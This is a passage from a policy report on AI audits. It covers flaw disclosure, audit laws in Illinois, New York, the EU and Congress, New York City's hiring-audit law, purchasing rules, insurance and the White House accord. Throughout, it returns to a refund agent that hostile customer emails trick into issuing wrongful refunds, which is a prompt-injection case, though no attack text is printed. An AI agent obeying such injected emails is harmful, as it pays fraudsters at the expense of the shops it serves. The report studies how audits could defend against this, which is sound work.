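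For most flaws, the assessor should publish the type of attack, the affected products, the attack's success rate and the fix, but send the emails that worked only to companies that need them for testing. Other shops can then learn to check the receiving account before every refund, without fraudsters getting the text of the emails. If a vendor does nothing by the agreed date, the assessor should name the product and explain how customers can protect themselves, but still keep the emails private. Companies should have to give a separate reason for withholding the success rate, because that number alone doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

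### How mature reporting and repair are

Flaw reporting is "in use". Researchers send reports to developers, bounty programmes pay for some of them, and CERT/CC can coordinate a response. It isn't yet "standardised", because one company may reward a report that another refuses to accept, and FLARE-AI is too new to have changed that. Outside investigation of incidents is "experimental", as the Hugging Face case shows. California and the EU require some incidents to be reported, but only for the most capable models and mostly for the most serious harm.

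## What makes companies submit to an audit?

An auditor can do nothing until a company grants access. Companies do so because a law requires it, a customer insists on it, an insurer asks for it, or they have promised to. These four reasons differ mainly in how easily a company can refuse.

| Source of demand | Who can refuse | What refusal costs | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Nobody it covers, though a company can argue that it falls outside | A fine, if the regulator notices | Often the public, with redactions |
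| Purchasing rule | Any seller that can afford to lose the customer | The contract | The buyer, usually in confidence |
| Insurance | Any company that can do without the cover | A higher price, an exclusion or no policy | The insurer |
| Voluntary commitment | Anyone, at any time | Reputation and political goodwill | Whoever the company chooses |

### What the laws require

Most AI laws require companies to report on themselves. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes the California and New York laws and parts of the EU AI Act as requiring companies to assess and disclose risks. Illinois added a requirement for independent verification in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable audit requirement.

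The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Makers of high-risk systems usually assess their own systems. They need an outside assessor, called a notified body, only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

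| Law | What it requires | Scope | Auditor | Frequency | Publication | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | **Independent audit** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A third party that the developer hires | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
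| New York RAISE Act | **Reporting** | Much the same developers | None required | Yearly review of the safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework and reports on new models | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | **Self-assessment**, with an independent assessment for some systems | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and AI in regulated products | Usually none; a notified body for the exceptions | Before sale and after a substantial change | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Listed uses: 2 December 2027 (was August 2026). Products: 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) |
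| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | **Reporting and self-assessment** | All such models, with extra duties for the most capable | None required by the Act | Throughout the model's life | A summary of the training data; other documents go to regulators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU's AI Office also has the power to investigate general-purpose models, which is different from auditing them regularly. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

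No row of the table applies to the refund agent. Its vendor didn't train a frontier model, and customer service isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a compliance audit. The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to write and follow a safety framework and to publish reports about its models. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

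The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so it could write a weak framework, follow it, and get a clean report.

The independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and ban payment by results. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers will have to work out whether it includes free computing credits, like those METR used in the Hugging Face investigation.

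Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read this material on site and forbid copying or even note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later. The public gets a redacted report, and so does the state, since the attorney general has no right under the Act to demand an unredacted copy.

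Refusing an audit could cost less than having one. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, their second-lowest level of assurance, costs $1 million or more. But a developer that pays the fine must still be audited, and a second refusal could cost it $3 million. A well-known developer would also have to explain to its customers why it had no audit.

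The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin in January 2028, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports are some way off. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives auditors time to build capacity, which they need because few teams can do this work now.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

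Congress could replace the state laws with a national audit requirement, but it has not passed one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would undergo a yearly independent compliance audit, as in Illinois. Their frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements, so developers would have less freedom to set lenient rules for themselves.

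The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

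Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

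### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires AI audits of software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

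The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

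In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing the number could help a rejected applicant sue.

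The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) explains why few employers worried about getting caught. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

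Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because an applicant who gets a rejection email doesn't know that software ranked her low, and so has no reason to complain. The law set fines of up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and counted each day of use separately. A year of illegal use could in theory cost more than $500,000, but the fines had little effect because nobody collected them.

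Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Coverage depends on a developer's revenue and the amount of computing it uses, which are harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager. From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Anyone will be able to spot missing audits by comparing that list with the audits on developers' websites. Developers also pay for the Act's administration, which should help the state afford staff to read the reports.

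Illinois's SB 315 has the same weakness as the New York City law, however, because it makes companies publish an audit without defining an acceptable result. Lawmakers who want audits to change behaviour need to specify what must happen after a bad finding and fund repeat audits of a sample, like those the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Do mandates protect big companies?

Critics of compulsory audits argue that large companies can absorb the cost and small rivals can't. Evidence for this comes from other laws. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% when the EU's data protection law took effect. The vendor market became about 17% more concentrated because the sites tended to drop smaller vendors. The US Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from one costly part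 of the audits it had introduced after Enron.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to SB 315, whose audit duty begins at $500 million in revenue. It would apply more to a law that made every vendor of an AI agent buy an audit, because a £30,000 audit is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns £100 million a year and 10% for one that earns £300,000.

Large developers can also gain by shaping the rules, and even one that sincerely wants audits may prefer the version that binds it least. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Anthropic drafted its own federal bill. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the leaked draft had some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law.

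Trade groups make a different argument, that fifty sets of state rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions, and that most of it is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate doesn't show what an audit requirement would cost. Illinois has dealt with some of the duplication by letting developers comply through a federal law if that law requires an equivalent independent audit.

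The more serious worry is that audits will become box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. If a law requires a yearly report before anyone knows how to do the tests well, auditors will fill the report with what they can measure, such as whether a policy exists. As with supervising auditors, this is a reason to leave the test methods out of the law, but not to delay the law. Developers have few reasons to pay for better methods until somebody requires an audit.

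### What customers can demand

Purchasing rules can reach companies that no audit law covers, such as the refund agent's vendor. In cyber security, they work well enough that firms get certified just to qualify for contracts. The UK government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014. In the United States, cloud providers need an independent security assessment under a scheme called FedRAMP to sell to most federal agencies. The Pentagon's newer scheme, CMMC, was due to require outside assessments of many more contractors from November 2026.

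Rules for buying AI are weaker. The US government's April 2025 guidance directs federal agencies to include testing and monitoring in their AI contracts, but it doesn't generally require an outside auditor. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for its AI suppliers. These could eventually create demand for AI audits, as CMMC did for cyber security assessments.

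A small buyer has little influence. Suppose 50 shops each pay the vendor £10,000 a year for the refund agent, and an audit costs £30,000. If one shop threatens to leave unless the vendor is audited, the vendor loses less by letting it go. If four shops do, the audit costs less than losing them, and the other 46 benefit from any repairs without having asked, so each shop has a reason to wait for the others. A trade association could solve this by writing one audit clause for all its members to put in their contracts.

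Vendors usually show a SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the results of audits required by AI purchasing rules would probably be shared the same way. The customer would get the information it needs, but researchers and other vendors with the same flaw would not see the findings.

### How an insurer could use an audit

Test results help an insurer estimate how often the refund agent will pay wrongly. Suppose a shop gets 2,000 hostile emails a year and the average wrongful refund is £100. At the original failure rate of 1.5%, the insurer should expect about £3,000 in losses a year. After 400 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.75%, so a cautious insurer would allow for £1,500. After 3,000 clean tests, it could allow for £200.

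A saving of £1,300 a year wouldn't persuade one shop to pay for the extra tests, but 5,000 shops running the same agent would together save £6.5 million a year. It makes more sense for the vendor to buy one thorough audit that every shop's insurer can use.

The auditor has to inspect the payment software to find out how much a shop could lose at once. A fraudster who finds wording that always gets a refund could get 5,000 refunds of £140 overnight, £700,000 in total. If the payment software stops all refunds after £5,000 in a day, the shop loses £5,000. The insurer could require that daily cap or charge more without it, and could refuse to pay if the shop had switched it off.

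Insurers still fear that one flaw will hit many customers at once. Even with the cap, 5,000 shops could together lose £25 million in one night. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. An audit can't remove this risk, but insurers can use it to see which model and software each customer depends on, and avoid covering too many customers who depend on the same ones.

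### Exclusions and the first AI policies

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that applies to almost any use of AI by the customer. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point.

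Some insurers check an AI system before they cover it. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models that its own specialists have reviewed. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when a model performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The AI Underwriting Company ties its cover to AIUC-1 certificates. Coalition, a cyber insurer, instead confirmed in 2024 that its ordinary policies cover some attacks involving AI.

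In the first three cases, the insurer or a company that earns money from the policy does much of the checking. Harms the policy doesn't cover may therefore get little attention, such as an agent wrongly refusing refunds to customers who never sue.

### Do insurers have enough loss data?

Insurers set prices from past claims and need many of them. If claims are independent, an insurer that has seen 100 can estimate their frequency to within about 20%, at 95% confidence. An insurer with 1,000 AI policies and a 1% chance of a claim on each per year would see about ten claims a year. It would take ten years to see 100, and by then nobody would be using the agents involved in the first claims.

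Cyber insurers had the same difficulty. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined insurers' filings with US regulators and found that some had based their prices on competitors' prices. The industry was still unprepared for ransomware more than two decades after the first policies. Fitch Ratings calculated that American insurers' direct losses on stand-alone cyber policies reached 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years.

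Insurers then raised prices and began to demand specific controls, above all a second login step besides the password. This changed what companies had to do, but insurers mostly checked it with questionnaires. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics firm hit by ransomware, alleging that the firm had claimed to use the second step widely but had used it only on its firewall. An auditor could have found this before the attack, when it would have helped both sides.

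AI insurers don't yet have enough data to price most policies from claims alone, which makes audits more useful to them. An insurer with few claims can use test results instead, if it accepts that the tests may not match what fraudsters do. This could work within a few years for frequent, small losses like wrongful refunds. There is no usable claims history for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and the largest developers can refuse an insurer's conditions by covering their own losses.

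### The White House accord

Voluntary commitments are the easiest for companies to make and to drop. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside assessor and a board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes the text at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

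Under the accord, each company agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the wording is "auditor or evaluator", a company could hire an evaluator to run some tests and never get an audit conclusion. The company's own intentions are also the standard for the assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

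The accord is not a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. A company that broke its public promise might face a claim that it had deceived consumers, but the accord's loose wording would make the claim hard to prove. For now, a signatory that refuses an audit would face embarrassment and might lose the White House's favour, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants government contracts.

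After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well. The reported milestones don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. OpenAI had already signed its four embedded assessors in November, partly to meet the accord.

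Three signatories are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they modelled it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. But FINRA gets much of its power from the government. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A standards body that AI developers could leave whenever they disliked a decision would not have that power.

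Companies sometimes weaken their own promises. thezvi notes that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a company could rewrite a voluntary promise to admit auditors just as easily. Such promises are still useful because they let auditors try out methods, as in the embedded assessments, before a legislature decides what to require.

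### How mature demand is

Demand for AI audits only just qualifies as "in use". Some vendors pay for AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 audits because customers ask for them, though each customer asks for something different. Insurance linked to audits is "experimental", since insurers have published little evidence that the systems they approve cause fewer losses. Legal demand for audits of frontier developers is also "experimental", because only one state law requires them, starting in 2028. The comptroller's findings put New York City's hiring law closer to "in use" than "supervised", even though it has a named regulator and daily fines.
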